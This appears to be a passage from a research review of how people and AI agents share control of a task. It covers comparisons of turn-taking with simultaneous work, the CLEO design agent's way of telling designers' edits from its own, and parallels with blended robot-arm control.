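For a smaller comparison, Shao and colleagues made a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns, with the person's controls disabled during the agent's turn. Twenty travel planners and twenty data analysts tried both versions with the same agent:

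| | Taking turns | Working at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of travel plan (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Quality of data analysis (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction, travel (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.95 |
| Satisfaction, data (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.25 |
| Preferred this version, each task | 30% | 70% |

All participants used the turn-taking version first. By the second session, they had practiced with the agent and knew what it was good at, which could explain some or all of the improvement. A fairer test would have half of the participants start with each version. The differences in quality are also small and come from the participants' own ratings. People seem to like being able to act at any moment, but the experiment doesn't show that this helps them correct more errors.

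### When the agent undid people's edits

Son and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when a person and an agent change the same thing. They first had ten professional designers create web pages in Figma, a design program, with an agent that worked on the same canvas. The designers told the agent aloud what they wanted and could select objects to show what they meant. A small character marked where the agent was working, and each change appeared as the agent made it.

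All ten participants said they felt they were working with the agent, rather than delegating a job and reviewing the result. Watching the agent helped them notice when it had misunderstood or when their own instructions had been unclear. Some prepared the next part of the page while it worked. Most also wanted to join in, for example by fixing a detail themselves instead of describing the change.

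After each round of work, the agent compared the canvas before and after, but it didn't separate the designer's changes from its own. If a designer moved a heading while the agent was working, the agent might treat the new position as a mistake and move the heading back. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview. Six of the ten also said that earlier experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt.

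These designers felt a strong sense of collaboration, but they had little effective control over anything the agent was still working on and could see it undoing their changes.

### How CLEO interpreted an edit

For the next study, Son and colleagues built CLEO, an agent that tries to work out who changed what. It records its own operations and compares their results with the canvas. For example, if CLEO made a blue button and the button on the canvas is now green, the designer must have changed the color. When CLEO starts a new request, it also compares the canvas with how it looked at the end of the last one and attributes any differences to the designer.

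In a separate step, a language model then decides whether the edit should change the plan, which is just a line or two, such as "Explore playful typography contrast". Its instructions are to keep the plan when in doubt, and to change it only if the designer's action contradicts the plan's overall direction or shows a fundamental shift. It should ignore style changes and other small edits, and give priority to anything the designer says aloud.

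Even when it keeps the plan, CLEO has other instructions not to delete or reverse the designer's changes unless she asks, and not to redo work she has already finished. If she copies something CLEO has made, CLEO should leave the copy alone.

Suppose the plan is to design a page with three product cards. If the user makes one card's heading larger, CLEO should keep both the plan and the larger heading. If she deletes the cards and starts laying out a photo gallery, CLEO should change the plan. The case is more difficult when she enlarges one heading to show what she wants on all three. Under the rule, this looks like a small change of style, so CLEO may leave the other two headings as they were. Son and colleagues recommend that future agents consider whether an edit is a local change or an example to follow.

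### What the designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks, one with detailed requirements and one open-ended. Two days were needed for each person, because the researchers interviewed them about recordings of their work after a day's break. The study covered 255 turns, each consisting of one request and everything CLEO did in response. A turn could include several kinds of behavior:

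| What the designer did | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched CLEO work | 70.2% |
| Left CLEO alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked alongside CLEO | 33.7% |
| Gave new instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped CLEO | 7.1% |

The designers worked alongside CLEO in 33.73% of turns (86 of 255). In some of these they edited the object that CLEO was working on, finished one of its remaining tasks or demonstrated a change. In others they copied unfinished work and developed it separately, which isn't really shared control even though both were working at the same time. Because the percentage is based on turns, a two-second edit counts as much as several minutes of joint work.

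Designers stepped in for several reasons besides correcting errors. They acted because of the quality of CLEO's work in about 39 turns and because of a misunderstanding of the task in about 27. But in about 37 turns they wanted to see or use a result sooner, in about 25 they were ready to work on details, and in about 11 CLEO's unfinished work gave them a new idea. Better agents would make the first two reasons less common, but not necessarily the others.

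People tended to edit the canvas when showing was easier than explaining and they had nothing more important to do. If they were busy, they were more likely to give a spoken instruction. They stopped CLEO when they thought it couldn't do the task or when they didn't know how else to help it. Some left a mistake alone because correcting it seemed like too much trouble.

This study shows that professionals will use shared control when an agent respects their edits. It doesn't show that sharing works better than a handoff, because all 12 designers used CLEO, with no handoff group for comparison. The first study isn't a proper control either, because its tasks were different and CLEO gained a stop button and the ability to take new instructions while working between the two studies.

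*DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds an interface for a task such as planning a trip, then uses the user's changes to that interface to guide what it builds next. In a study with 24 people, the system improved efficiency and usability compared with a baseline. This supports the idea that an agent can learn from direct edits, but it doesn't test the user and agent acting at the same time, because the edits guide the agent's next step.

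### How this compares with a robot arm

Each change in a shared document comes from either the person or the agent, whereas a blended movement combines input from both. The closest equivalent on a robot is dividing control by axis, with the person controlling some axes and the robot controlling the others. CLEO's instructions in effect give the agent an arbitration weight of 0 for anything the designer has changed and 1 for the rest of its task, until she tells it otherwise.

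It also takes longer to gain effective control of CLEO than of the robot in *BlenDAgger*, where adaptive blending typically gave people control within a fraction of a second. A designer can change the canvas immediately, but CLEO takes her change into account only in its next round of work, and its instructions tell it to do as much as possible in each round. She can usually repair whatever it does in the meantime, at least on a canvas.

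Felt agency is harder to compare because researchers in the software studies mostly asked about steering, satisfaction and usefulness, which only partly overlap with a sense of control. Zhu and colleagues, who reviewed 106 papers, cite an experiment in which people trusted agents less and felt less in control when the agents had more autonomy in moral decisions. That resembles some of the robot results, but making a decision on a person's behalf is different from changing the path of their hand.

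Nearly all the corrections in these studies are people fixing the agent's errors. A blended robot arm can also steady the person's hand, but CLEO is instructed to preserve the user's changes, including accidental ones. If she accidentally drags the price off a product card, CLEO should leave it off unless she asks for help. An agent that restored the price would catch more of her mistakes, but it would sometimes undo changes she meant to make, as the first agent did.
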